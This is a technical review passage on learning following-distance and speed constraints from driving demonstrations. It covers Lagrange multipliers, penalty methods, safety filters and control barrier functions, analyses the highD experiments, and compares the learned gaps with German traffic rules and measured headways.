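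The problem remains with log replay because the policy has no access to the upcoming part of the recording. The surrounding cars are therefore as unpredictable to the ego vehicle as real traffic.

### What the inference takes for granted

All these methods assume a known reward, and even a reward that ranks every choice correctly can give misleading results if its scale is wrong. If the four gaps earned 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the order of preference would be the same, but forbidding 10 metres would make the ten drives about 430 times as likely, not 30,500. The model would also spread choices more evenly and predict more drives at 40 metres. Forbidding that gap would then reduce the KL divergence by 0.21, so the greedy algorithm would add the constraint it had rejected.

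Baert and colleagues found something similar with one of their simulated robots, a swimmer that learned from a simulated expert. They varied the weight on entropy, which plays the opposite role to $\beta$, so a higher weight means more random choices. With a weight of 0.0001, the trained swimmer broke the true constraint in 0.2% of time steps. The figure rose to 33% when the weight was ten times smaller and to 12% when it was ten times larger. The researchers could tune the weight because they had the true constraint to check against, which isn't possible for a limit that human drivers never state.

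The methods also assume that drivers pursue the reward nearly as well as they can. Baert and colleagues warn that poor demonstrations can make the method heavily penalize places where nothing is wrong. If a recording included only timid drivers, their caution would look like a rule. People may also systematically misjudge rare dangers, and McPherson and colleagues suggest replacing the average reward with a measure that reflects how people weigh risks.

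The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations as if each driver had chosen independently, but motorway drivers don't. When twenty cars are stuck behind the same lorry, its speed limits all of them, and their trajectories contain much less information than twenty drives on different days. The factor of 30,500 assumes ten independent decisions, so it would considerably overstate the evidence if the drives came from one platoon of cars.

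The state has to include whatever the drivers were responding to. Baert and colleagues mention that people leave more room behind a truck. If the network's input doesn't distinguish trucks from cars, the data will contain both short and long gaps in situations that look identical. A hard constraint has to permit the short gaps, so the learned rule won't require the extra room behind trucks.

Anwar and colleagues' feasibility function scores each moment separately, so it can't represent a rule that allows a short gap only for a few seconds after another car cuts in. To learn such a rule, the network would need an input that records how long the gap has been short.

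## How is a learned constraint imposed on a driving policy?

Inference produces a cost function or a feasibility score, which affects how a car drives only once engineers train a policy to respect it or check the policy's actions against it. Each round of the inference loop also requires this step. Methods differ in whether the constraint holds on every drive or only on average, and in whether it holds during training.

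### The Lagrange multiplier

The usual method is to charge the policy for its costs. The policy maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Engineers don't have to guess the price, because training keeps adjusting it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta\,(\bar c-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the policy's current average cost, $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it.

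In the four-gap example, gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres earn rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that a gap under 20 metres costs 1 and may occur on 5% of trips. Only the 10-metre gap is affected, and its value drops from 3 to $3-\lambda$. A maximum-entropy driver then picks it with probability

$$p_{10}=\frac{e^{3-\lambda}}{e^{3-\lambda}+e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}}$$

This equals 0.05 when $\lambda$ is about 3.54. With that multiplier, the 10-metre gap is worth −0.54, less than the 40-metre gap, and the driver keeps 20 metres on 63% of trips. The table shows the multiplier as it rises from zero, with a step size of 1 and a policy that adapts fully after each update.

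| Updates | Multiplier | Trips at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 39% |
| 5 | 1.85 | 22% |
| 10 | 2.49 | 13% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 8% |
| Limit | 3.54 | 5% |

The policy exceeds the constraint budget the whole time the penalty is rising, and progress toward meeting the budget slows as the excess shrinks. A real car trained this way would tailgate on the road during that period, which is one reason researchers train in simulation.

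A neural network adapts more gradually than this idealised driver. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Drive with the current policy in simulation, and record the reward and cost at every time step.
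2. Estimate two advantages for each action: how much more reward it brought than the policy usually collects from that state, and how much more cost.
3. Make the action more likely if its reward advantage exceeds $\lambda$ times its cost advantage, and less likely otherwise. PPO clips this change, so the policy gains nothing by moving an action's probability more than a set fraction in one update.
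4. Update $\lambda$.

The benchmark surrounds the ego vehicle with recorded human traffic from highD. It uses this algorithm to train the simulated expert with the true constraint, and then to train most of the policies that have to learn the constraint from that expert's demonstrations. One highway run took 10 to 12 hours.

If training finds the best policy for the constrained problem, the average cost stays within the budget. The limit is soft because it applies only to the average, so in the example one trip in twenty is still entirely tailgating. The average also covers all kinds of traffic, so a policy can keep long gaps on quiet roads and use its whole budget in dense traffic, where following closely gains the most. A budget of zero doesn't solve the problem for a maximum-entropy driver, because no finite multiplier reduces the probability of the 10-metre gap to zero, so the multiplier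 would rise forever.

How engineers define the cost of a drive also affects what the budget limits. If they add up the costs of all time steps, the budget limits the average number of violating steps per drive. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter cost, 1 minus the feasibility score of the whole trajectory. With this cost, the budget limits roughly the share of drives that contain a violation. This works only if permitted actions score very close to 1.

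The multiplier $\lambda$ can also oscillate. A deterministic policy that always picks the gap with the highest value keeps 10 metres while $\lambda$ is below 1 and 20 metres when it is above 1. With a 5% budget, $\lambda$ rises by $0.95\eta$ after each round of tailgating and falls by $0.05\eta$ after each round without it, so the policy tailgates in about one round out of twenty. This meets the budget on average over training, but the policy that engineers save at the end tailgates either on every trip or on none.

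In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) saw the multiplier oscillate in a grid world, though they used it there to adjust the constraint, not to train the policy. Most of the simulated expert's demonstrations satisfied the learned constraint at first, but this share fell as the multiplier oscillated. The learned constraint was still roughly correct, with some noise.

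Even when the multiplier stabilises, a policy can drive badly if it can satisfy the constraint in an unintended way. When Liu and colleagues tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres, policies trained with the true constraint often left the road to keep that distance.

### The penalty method

A penalty method charges only for the part of the cost that exceeds the budget, at a fixed rate. In the four-gap example any rate of at least 3.54 works, and the driver then tailgates on exactly 5% of trips. At a rate of 2 the figure is 20%. A high rate therefore looks like the safe choice, but Gaurav and colleagues avoid adding such a term to PPO because its gradient would interfere with learning the task. They alternate between two updates of the policy's parameters $\theta$ instead:

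$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_1\nabla_\theta\max\big(0,\,J_c(\theta)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_2\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)$$

$J_c(\theta)$ is the policy's expected total cost, and $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss, which ignores cost. The algorithm repeats the left-hand update, the feasibility projection, until the expected cost is within the budget, and skips it if the cost is already within budget. The right-hand update then improves the reward.

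If the policy chose the 10-metre gap on 64% of trips, the projection would lower the preference for that gap and raise mainly the preference for 20 metres, until the 10-metre share fell to 5%. The reward update would then push the share up again, since the 10-metre gap still earns the most reward, and the next projection would bring it back to 5%. This method has no penalty weight that can oscillate, but engineers have to balance two learning rates. In the highD experiments, the learning rate for the projection was a twentieth of that for the reward update.

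Because each round ends with a reward update, the finished policy can slightly exceed the budget. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees feasibility during or after that update, but report that it approximately holds in practice. The evidence for this is weak, since their training curves come from simulated experts and a single random seed. The projection also doesn't necessarily lead to the nearest policy within the budget, so it may sacrifice more reward than necessary.

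They used the method to learn from about 100 human trajectories in highD, with a budget of 0.1 and three rounds of inference. Training took about five hours on average, compared with three and a half for Anwar and colleagues' method. For their simulated robots and for lane changes from exiD, they switched to a well-optimised version of PPO with a multiplier. The inference can use either algorithm to train the policy, as long as that algorithm solves the constrained problem well.

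### Adding the constraint to the reward

Adversarial methods have no budget at all. They build on generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy earns more when the network cannot tell them apart. In the benchmark's version, generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL), the network's output serves as a feasibility score $\zeta$ and changes the reward directly:

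$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\zeta(s,a)$$

A score of 1 leaves the reward unchanged, and a score near 0 subtracts a very large amount from it. Gaurav and colleagues use the same formula, with $1-c$ in place of $\zeta$, in a baseline they call GAIL-Constraint.

The formula is sound in principle because adding $\log\zeta$ to the reward multiplies a trajectory's weight $e^{r}$ by $\zeta$, which gives the same driver model that the inference assumes. For example, if the 10-metre gap scores 0.029, adding its logarithm lowers the reward by 3.54, and the driver behaves exactly as it would with the multiplier.

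Nothing corrects the size of the penalty. If an engineer doubles all four rewards, the same score of 0.029 lets the driver tailgate on 16% of trips, whereas a multiplier would rise to 4.80 and bring the rate back to 5%. The small penalties for scores slightly below 1 also add up. At a score of 0.99 per step, the policy loses 2.5 points in ten seconds of driving. If leaving the road ends the drive, the policy may learn to leave the road early to avoid further deductions.

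This could explain GACL's benchmark results. With demonstrations from the simulated expert, GACL had the lowest violation rates of the four methods on the highway, but its average rewards were −19 under the speed limit and −17 under the distance limit, while the other methods averaged between −1 and 5. Liu and colleagues attribute the low rewards to how often GACL's car left the road, and a car that drives very little can easily have a low violation rate.

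### Discarding forbidden plans

A conventional motion planner generates many candidate plans for the next few seconds, scores each one and carries out the best one. Engineers can impose a learned constraint by making the planner discard every plan the constraint forbids, as Rezaee and Yadmellat did in the planner they tested on NGSIM. In the four-gap example, the planner would discard the 10-metre gap and always keep a 20-metre gap.

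No policy has to be trained, and the limit applies to every decision from the first drive onwards. Because the limit is learned, any errors in the inference carry over into those decisions. Engineers also have to choose a cut-off that turns a score between 0 and 1 into a yes or no. If the cut-off is too low, the planner will tailgate, and if it is too high, the planner can't make manoeuvres that human drivers use every day.

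A strict filter can reject every candidate plan. If another car cuts in and leaves a 12-metre gap, every plan starts with a gap under 20 metres, so the filter rejects them all, including the plan to brake gently. The planner then needs a fallback, such as choosing the plan with the highest feasibility score. Engineers have to design this fallback by hand, and the planner uses it when the constraint matters most.

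A filter can also work badly with a policy that learned without it. Suppose the left lane is worth 5 to a car that may tailgate there and 1 to a car that may not, while the right lane is worth 2. A policy trained without the limit moves left, and the filter then stops it from tailgating, which leaves it with 1. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, avoid this by building the restriction into the learning. Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and their version considers only permitted actions there:

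$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\ \text{permitted in}\ s'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The left lane is then worth 1 from the start, and the car stays on the right. Kalweit and colleagues wrote the constraints themselves and combined them with a reward inferred from demonstrations that ignored the constraints. They applied the method to lane changes in the traffic simulator SUMO, using the equivalent of 30 minutes of simulated demonstrations. The method still requires at least one permitted action in every state.

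### Safety layers at run time

Engineers can put a similar check behind a trained policy. A *shield* examines each action before the car carries it out and replaces it if a rule forbids it. A *control barrier function* does this for continuous controls such as acceleration, and corrects them by degrees. It is a function $B(x)$ of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter picks the control $u$ closest to the policy's own choice that satisfies

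$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha\big(B(x)\big)\ge 0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The car may approach the edge, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

For a minimum gap of 20 metres, let $B$ be the gap minus 20 and $\alpha(B)$ be $0.2B$. If the filter could set the car's speed directly, the condition would limit it to the speed of the car in front plus 0.2 m/s for every metre beyond the minimum. Behind a car at 30 m/s, the limit is 34 m/s at a gap of 40 metres and 31 m/s at 25 metres. If the policy chooses 33 m/s, the filter leaves that speed unchanged at 40 metres but lowers it to 31 m/s at 25 metres. Real cars need time to brake, so a valid barrier function also has to depend on both cars' speeds, like the distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

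A car that starts inside the safe set then stays inside it on every drive, however poorly the policy has learned. The proof requires an accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and controls strong enough to satisfy the condition everywhere. On a motorway, the model must also include limits on what other drivers might do.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) learn the barrier function from demonstrations. They start with a simple controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. They train a classifier to distinguish the states this controller visits from those the expert visits, and use its labels to train a neural barrier function. They then use the barrier function to filter the controller's actions and train the classifier on the new trajectories, repeating the process until the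 trajectories resemble the expert's.

The approach builds on a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under certain conditions, ideal constraint inference recovers both the failures themselves and every state from which failure has become unavoidable. The inferred constraint would therefore forbid a gap too short to brake in, even before a crash. A filter must detect such states early enough to act.

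Yang and Sibai tested the method on four simulated tasks, using demonstrations from simulated experts. A point robot, a pendulum and a simple car with a fixed speed each entered the forbidden region in at most 1.8% of runs. A six-variable quadrotor hit the ground in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% for a barrier function trained on the true labels. Part of the higher rate came from a shortcut that trained the barrier only in the last round. Without the shortcut, training took about 25% longer and the rate fell to 9.3%.

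These failures show that a learned barrier can lose its mathematical guarantee, which applies only if the network satisfies the condition everywhere. The results also depended on the classifier's threshold for an unsafe label, and the best value ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across tasks. Yang and Sibai mention tailgating as an example of a failure that is hard to specify, but none of their tasks includes traffic.

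### Highway driving with given limits

Two studies from 2026 compare multipliers with more direct interventions on simulated highways. Both use distance rules written by engineers and no demonstrations, so they test only how well each method enforces a limit.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) check whether the cars ahead and behind are at a safe distance, both in the ego vehicle's lane and in the next one. For each of the 16 possible results, a table lists which of four actions the car may take: speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane. If only the car ahead is too close, the ego vehicle may slow down or change lane. If the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the next lane isn't free, no action is safe, and the table defaults to holding speed. The full system has eleven networks for different subsets of the actions,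 so when the check rejects one network's choice, another network chooses among the remaining actions.

They compared it with several alternatives on a two-lane road, both in ordinary traffic and in traffic where neighbouring cars sometimes cut in abruptly. The table gives the share of test drives without a collision.

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Abrupt cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a collision penalty | 8.6% | 5.0% |
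| Lagrange multiplier | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Action check | 100% | 38.0% |
| Action check with extended rules | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full system | 100% | 92.9% |

The plain action check did no better than the multiplier against abrupt cut-ins. Most of the improvement came with the extended rules, which, among other things, count a car near the lane boundary as being in both lanes. A filter protects only against dangers its rule covers. How the rule defined a car's lane mattered more here than how the system chose among permitted actions.

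Yan and colleagues capped the ego vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is slow for a highway and limits how far their results apply to motorways. At their maximum braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 10 m/s, but 75 metres from 30 m/s.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a multiplier with supervision during training. The cost is zero at a time gap of 1.2 seconds or more and rises steadily to 1 as the gap closes. When the cost exceeds a threshold, a teacher policy trained earlier on a simpler task takes over from the student policy for the rest of the drive. The threshold rises as the student needs less help, so the teacher gradually takes over less often. The multiplier also controls how strongly the student's learning favours actions that the teacher would take.

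In simulated traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, the trained student crashed in 1% to 2% of drives. PPO with a multiplier but without a teacher crashed in 5% to 6% and drove more slowly, at about 20 m/s compared with 22 m/s. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the reward can differ from the teacher's while the student and teacher share control, but they state that their analysis does not guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint.

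In replayed traffic from the Hollywood Freeway, the student's crash rate rose to 9%, and the rate for PPO with a multiplier rose to 15%. Replayed cars don't brake for the ego vehicle, which probably accounts for some of the increase. The student also averaged 79 km/h in this test, faster than any vehicle Krajewski and colleagues found in the NGSIM freeway data. Either it overtook nearly every other car, or the replay preserved little of the original congestion.

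## What following distance do the methods learn from real highway recordings?

Gaurav and colleagues inferred from about 100 human drives in highD that a car travelling at 72 km/h should stay 60 to 80 metres behind the car ahead. Typical drivers in the same dataset follow at about half that distance. Either most drivers ignore this limit, or the inferred distance reflects something other than a limit.

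### The two alternating steps

Gaurav and colleagues don't use a probability model of the driver. Their method adjusts the cost function until no policy can stay within the budget and still earn more reward than the humans did. Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ be the average total reward and cost of a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_H$ be the policy the humans follow. Round $k$ consists of a policy step and a constraint step:

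$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\, J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

$$c\leftarrow\arg\max_{c}\,\min_{i\le k} J_c(\pi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_H)\le\varepsilon$$

The policy step solves the usual constrained problem, with budget $\varepsilon$, and adds the resulting policy to a collection. The constraint step then raises the lowest cost of any policy in the collection as far as possible, while keeping the cost of the human drives within the budget. If a policy's cost rises above the budget, the next policy step can't choose it again.

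In the four-gap example, the humans kept 20 metres on 70% of trips and 30 metres on the rest. The first policy always keeps 10 metres, so the constraint step raises the cost of that gap, which adds no cost to the human trips. If the cost is 1 and the budget is 0.1, the second policy keeps 10 metres on 10% of trips and 20 metres on the others. If the cost of 10 metres then rises to 10, the budget allows that gap on only 1% of trips, and later rounds can reduce this share further.

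A policy that always keeps a 20-metre gap still gets a higher reward than the human drivers, who sometimes kept 30 metres. To rule this policy out, the method has to assign a cost of about 0.14 to a 20-metre gap. The learned cost then restricts a gap that the drivers were free to choose, as the feasibility function does.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the humans, under three assumptions:

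- The reward is never negative. They consider this harmless because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best. That isn't true of a drive that ends on arrival, where extra reward per step would favour driving slowly.
- The number of possible policies is finite. This holds on any computer, although the number is enormous.
- No other policy earns exactly the same reward as the humans. This is doubtful for driving, since two drivers who brake at slightly different moments can arrive at the same time.

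The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure stops at a policy that differs from the humans'. The human drives were within the budget in every round, so each policy in the collection must have earned at least as much reward as the humans, and by the third assumption it earned more. Now consider a cost that is simply proportional to the reward:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\varepsilon\,\frac{r(s,a)}{J_r(\pi_H)}$$

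Under this cost function, the humans' cost equals the budget, and every policy in the collection exceeds it. The constraint step could therefore have ruled out the final policy, so there was no reason to stop the procedure.

The theorem guarantees human-like trajectories, but not that the cost function matches any limit the drivers had in mind. The cost function in the proof only forbids earning more reward than the humans did. If a car is rewarded for progress, it must not progress faster than they did, regardless of its distance to the car ahead.

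### The practical algorithm

In practice, Gaurav and colleagues have about 100 human trajectories and not the humans' policy. They also replace the cheapest policy in the collection with a mixture of all the policies so far, because the original step is hard to optimise. The constraint step then minimises

$$L(c)=-J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}})+w\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_H)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $w$, set to 15, is the weight on exceeding the human budget. This is the penalty method again, applied to the cost function instead of the policy. The mixture costs them the convergence guarantee, though they report that the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

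In practice, the cost function is a neural network whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the choice of budget matters. Without that cap, doubling the budget and every cost would give the same limit. When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99 in two grid worlds, the method gave high costs to more and more states.

Conflicting updates arise once the policies drive like the humans. To reduce them, the method trains a density model on the human data. This neural network estimates how common each combination of state and action is, and it flags a step as unlike human driving if the step's negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the human average. The method then weights each policy drive in proportion to its share of flagged steps, and the mixture favours policies with more flagged steps.

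In the four-gap example, this means trips at 10 metres count fully and trips at 20 metres don't count at all, so nothing raises the cost of a 20-metre gap. But the same cut-off would also flag a 30-metre gap, which the humans chose on three trips in ten, so uncommon human behaviour can count as evidence of what humans avoid.

Gaurav and colleagues tested these additions with simulated experts. Without the mixture or the reweighting, the method tended to diverge or cycle in one grid world. They found that reweighting sped up convergence in two of the four tasks, but describe the overall improvement as minor.

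With both additions, the method recovered known constraints with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08 on the four tasks, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method and 0.12 to 0.31 for GAIL-Constraint. Gaurav and colleagues note that Anwar's method may have needed more careful tuning for each task. The simulated experts also pursued exactly the reward that the methods assumed, whereas human drivers do not.

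### The highD experiment

The human trajectories all come from one of the 60 highD recordings, number 17, which is included in the code that Gaurav and colleagues released. In their simulator, the ego vehicle starts at one end of a straight road and has to reach the other end without hitting another car. The policy controls only acceleration, so it can't change lanes. The policy observes 14 features of the scene, but the constraint network receives only two of them, the ego vehicle's speed and the distance between its centre and that of the car in front.

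Gaurav and colleagues ran their new method and the two baselines with five random seeds each and averaged the results. All three methods learned to require a longer distance at higher speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), they required roughly 60 to 80 metres. At 40 m/s (144 km/h), the new method required 125 to 150 metres and the baselines 160 to 180. These distances correspond to time gaps of about 3 to 4 seconds for the new method and up to 4.5 seconds for the baselines. The baselines also heavily penalized some very long gaps, which no safety rule would forbid.

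These distances include half the length of each car. Drivers and traffic rules use the bumper-to-bumper distance, which is 5 metres shorter for two ordinary cars. Subtracting those 5 metres shortens the time gaps by only 0.25 seconds at 20 m/s and 0.125 seconds at 40 m/s, so the way distance is measured explains little of the difference from typical human driving.

### The gaps that drivers keep

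*Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured time gaps once a second in highD, excluding those under 0.5 seconds or over 25 seconds. The most frequent gap was about 0.9 seconds. The best-fitting distribution has a median of 1.7 seconds and puts about three quarters of the gaps below 2.8 seconds, the shortest gap the learned constraints allow. The results for exiD are almost the same.

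Other studies measured similar time gaps. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *FollowNet*, selected 12,540 stretches of highD in which a vehicle followed the same leader for at least 15 seconds, and found gaps centred around one second. *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars* (2021) gives average gaps of 1.53 seconds for cars that changed lanes and 2.76 seconds for heavy vehicles that did. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found an average of 1.42 seconds on highways in a separate collection of everyday driving.

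*Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) instead measured the shortest gap each highD vehicle reached while the drone was filming it. Two thirds of the vehicles came within two seconds of the one ahead, and 35% came within one second. Many of these moments were brief and occurred during lane changes or in stop-and-go traffic. But among vehicles averaging more than 30 km/h, 12.6% still spent at least a second at a gap of 0.9 seconds or less.

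### What the rules ask for

German law normally requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, according to BGN, a German statutory accident insurer. The law doesn't set a general following distance in metres or seconds. A common rule of thumb is a distance in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is a gap of 1.8 seconds at any speed. The Czech Ministry of the Interior's *Traffic Rules* gives travellers to Germany the example of 50 metres at 100 km/h.

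The two-second advice is therefore only slightly stricter. *Table of fines*, a guide to German traffic penalties, gives both rules for roads outside towns. In tunnels, car drivers should keep two seconds and drivers of heavy goods vehicles four under a European directive, according to CEDR, the association of European road directors. Trucks over 3.5 tonnes must also keep at least 50 metres when travelling above 50 km/h on German motorways, as Kruber and colleagues note. Car drivers in Germany can be fined for following at less than 0.9 seconds, according to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

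The table compares these figures with the learned constraints, all measured bumper to bumper. The highD figures use the overall time gap at both speeds.

| | At 72 km/h | At 144 km/h | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the two baselines | 55–75 m | 155–175 m | 2.8–4.4 s |
| Learned by the new method | 55–75 m | 120–145 m | 2.8–3.8 s |
| Two-second advice | 40 m | 80 m | 2.0 s |
| Half the speedometer reading | 36 m | 72 m | 1.8 s |
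| Median gap in highD | 34 m | 69 m | 1.7 s |
| Most frequent gap in highD | 19 m | 37 m | 0.9 s |
| German threshold for fines | 18 m | 36 m | 0.9 s |

The learned gaps are much closer to the 3.4 seconds that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives at 108 km/h when the rear car brakes weakly. The method learns only from human drives and uses no information about braking distances, so a gap that most drivers don't keep is a poor estimate of their limit, even if an engineer might welcome that much caution.

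### Where the extra distance might come from

Gaurav and colleagues report values at 72 and 144 km/h, both unusual speeds in highD. Kruber and colleagues found peaks in the speed distribution at about 90 and 120 km/h, and only 6.4% of vehicles averaged 80 km/h or less. If recording 17 is similar, the reported values come from few drivers, and the network may have estimated them largely from data at neighbouring speeds.

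At high speed, long gaps may also reflect empty roads. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), a study by UDV, the German insurers' accident research institute, used drones to measure about 140,000 gaps on three-lane motorways. Between 100 and 140 km/h, 35% to 49% of the gaps were under two seconds. Above 160 km/h, only 19% were under two seconds, and 60% were over four. The institute attributes this to people driving this fast mainly when traffic is sparse. A method given only speed and distance could easily learn these long gaps as a rule for following at high speed.

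With only the same two inputs, the learned constraint can't account for other influences on following distance, such as lane, the type of vehicle ahead and traffic flow. UDV found that on two-lane motorways, more than 60% of gaps in the left lane were under two seconds, compared with only 23% in the right lane. Its measurements also confirm that cars leave more room behind trucks. In highD, the average shortest gap fell as traffic flow increased, with a correlation of −0.94.

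Drivers also move closer to the car ahead before overtaking. On three-lane motorways, UDV found that 68% of cars that moved out from behind another car had been less than 50 metres behind it. The simulated ego vehicle can't overtake, so it has less need to close the gap than the drivers it learns from.

Part of the gap could come from an error in converting units. The constraint network received distances in pixels, which Gaurav and colleagues convert at about 2.5 metres per pixel, whereas Kruber and colleagues give 10 centimetres per pixel for the original video. The simulator may well use a coarser map, but an error in the conversion factor would change every learned distance in proportion.

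### Human driving inside the forbidden region

Gaurav and colleagues plot the learned cost against speed and distance, and mark the combinations that the human drivers reached. Some of these combinations have a high cost, though fewer do with the new method than with the baselines. Because the constraint is soft, the budget permits some high-cost combinations.

Because the cost can't exceed 1, the constraint step has a simple ideal solution. It assigns a cost of 1 to the states that the policies visit most often relative to the humans, and continues down the list until the cost of the human drives reaches the budget. Statisticians use the same calculation to design a test that detects as much as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. Here, the false alarms are the human points in the forbidden region, and the budget sets how many are allowed.

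For highD the budget was 0.1, and each step counted for 1% less than the one before. Over a long drive the step weights add up to about 100, so only about a thousandth of the humans' weighted driving could be in the forbidden region. A forbidden first step uses 1 unit of the budget, so one drive in ten could contain one. A forbidden step 230 steps later uses only 0.1, so every drive could contain one. Human points from late in a drive are therefore much more likely to end up in the forbidden region.

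The practical algorithm enforces even this budget loosely. When the human drives exceed the budget, a state's cost keeps rising as long as the weighted policy drives visit that state more than 15 times as often as the human drives do. The overlap may also be less serious than it looks in the plot, which marks a combination that one driver reached for an instant the same way as one where many drivers spent most of their time.

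These factors can explain the scattered human points, but not a three-second limit. If two thirds of the 100 drivers came within two seconds of the car ahead, as in highD generally, and each spent ten early steps there at the full cost of 1, the average human cost would be over 6, more than 60 times the budget. Either these 100 drivers kept unusually long gaps, or a two-second gap cost well below 1, or training ended with the average human cost above the budget.

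Light traffic alone probably wouldn't have made the drivers so unusual. On three-lane motorways at 30% to 55% of capacity, UDV found that about 30% of cars following another car were still less than two seconds behind it. Incomplete training is a plausible explanation, since the highD experiment had only three rounds, compared with ten in the small simulated tasks.

### Lane changes without traffic

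Gaurav and colleagues also learned a constraint from about 1,000 human lane changes in five randomly chosen exiD scenarios. They selected drives with a single lane change and no other vehicles around. The state is the ego vehicle's signed distance from the centre line of the target lane. The action is its sideways speed, which the policy sets directly.

The new method learned that a car should move towards the target lane. When the car is ten metres away, the learned constraint permits only movement towards the lane, at about 1 m/s or more. At 2.5 metres, it permits any sideways speed the policy can choose. GAIL-Constraint learned a blurred region that excluded some of what the human drivers did. Anwar and colleagues' method found no sensible constraint in over 32 hours of training, while the new method took less than two and a half hours.

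The learned constraint is reasonable, but it barely limits driving. A policy trained to reach the target lane gains nothing by steering away from it, so a well-trained policy would satisfy this constraint even if it weren't imposed. The method probably learned it from early policies that still steered badly. The strictest part of the constraint also applies 10 metres from the target line, much further than a driver in the next lane would be. Because there are no other cars in the scene, the experiment can't show how much room people leave when they change lanes, which is the harder question for an automated car.

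### Judging the result without a true constraint

Nobody knows the true constraint in either experiment, so Gaurav and colleagues can't calculate the error they report for the simulated tasks. They judge the highD result partly by whether the required distance grows with speed. This test is easy to pass because even a fixed time gap requires more distance at higher speeds. It also doesn't separate good methods from bad ones, since both baselines passed it.

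Comparing the trained policy's driving with the humans' would be a stronger check, but a good match wouldn't prove the constraint is right. In a test with a simulated two-legged robot, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the simulated expert's behaviour better on average than the new method did, though results varied a lot between runs. However, Anwar and colleagues' method had seven times the new method's error in the constraint.

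Even with perfect measurements, the recordings don't contain one obvious minimum gap. Kruber and colleagues found that 7.9% of highD vehicles came within half a second of the one ahead at some point, and 0.4% came within a fifth of a second. A hard constraint would therefore have to permit near-collision gaps. Any longer limit treats some drivers as exceptions, and the budget determines how many. The researchers chose the budget of 0.1 rather than measuring it.

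Researchers can test a learned constraint in some useful ways without knowing the true one. They could repeat the training with different budgets, or on a recording from another site, to see whether the learned gap stays the same. They could also count how often drivers left out of the training data follow more closely than the learned gap allows. A three-second limit would fail this check on highD as a whole, because two thirds of the vehicles came within two seconds of the one ahead.

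## How well do the methods recover speed and distance limits that are known in advance?

Nobody could check the three-second gap that Gaurav and colleagues inferred from human drivers, because the drivers' real limit is unknown. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues set a speed limit and a minimum distance themselves, trained a program to drive within each one, and gave its drives to the inference methods as demonstrations.

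In the highway task, only the surrounding traffic is human, although Liu and colleagues introduce the task as one of following constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories. They explain elsewhere that a benchmark must make it possible to check whether a learned constraint is correct, which human recordings don't allow.

They trained the expert with a cost of 1 for every time step that broke the limit, and then kept only its drives without a violation. The result is much cleaner than any recording of people. Every demonstration obeys the limit, and the expert pursued the same reward that the inference methods assume. (A separate test on simulated robots uses experts that sometimes break the rule.)

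### The highway task

Liu and colleagues cut the highD recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps, or less than 40 seconds at 25 frames a second. For each drive, the simulator picks a scenario at random and makes one of the recorded cars the ego vehicle, which the policy controls. The ego vehicle starts at its recorded speed and has to reach the destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. The other cars repeat their recorded movements.

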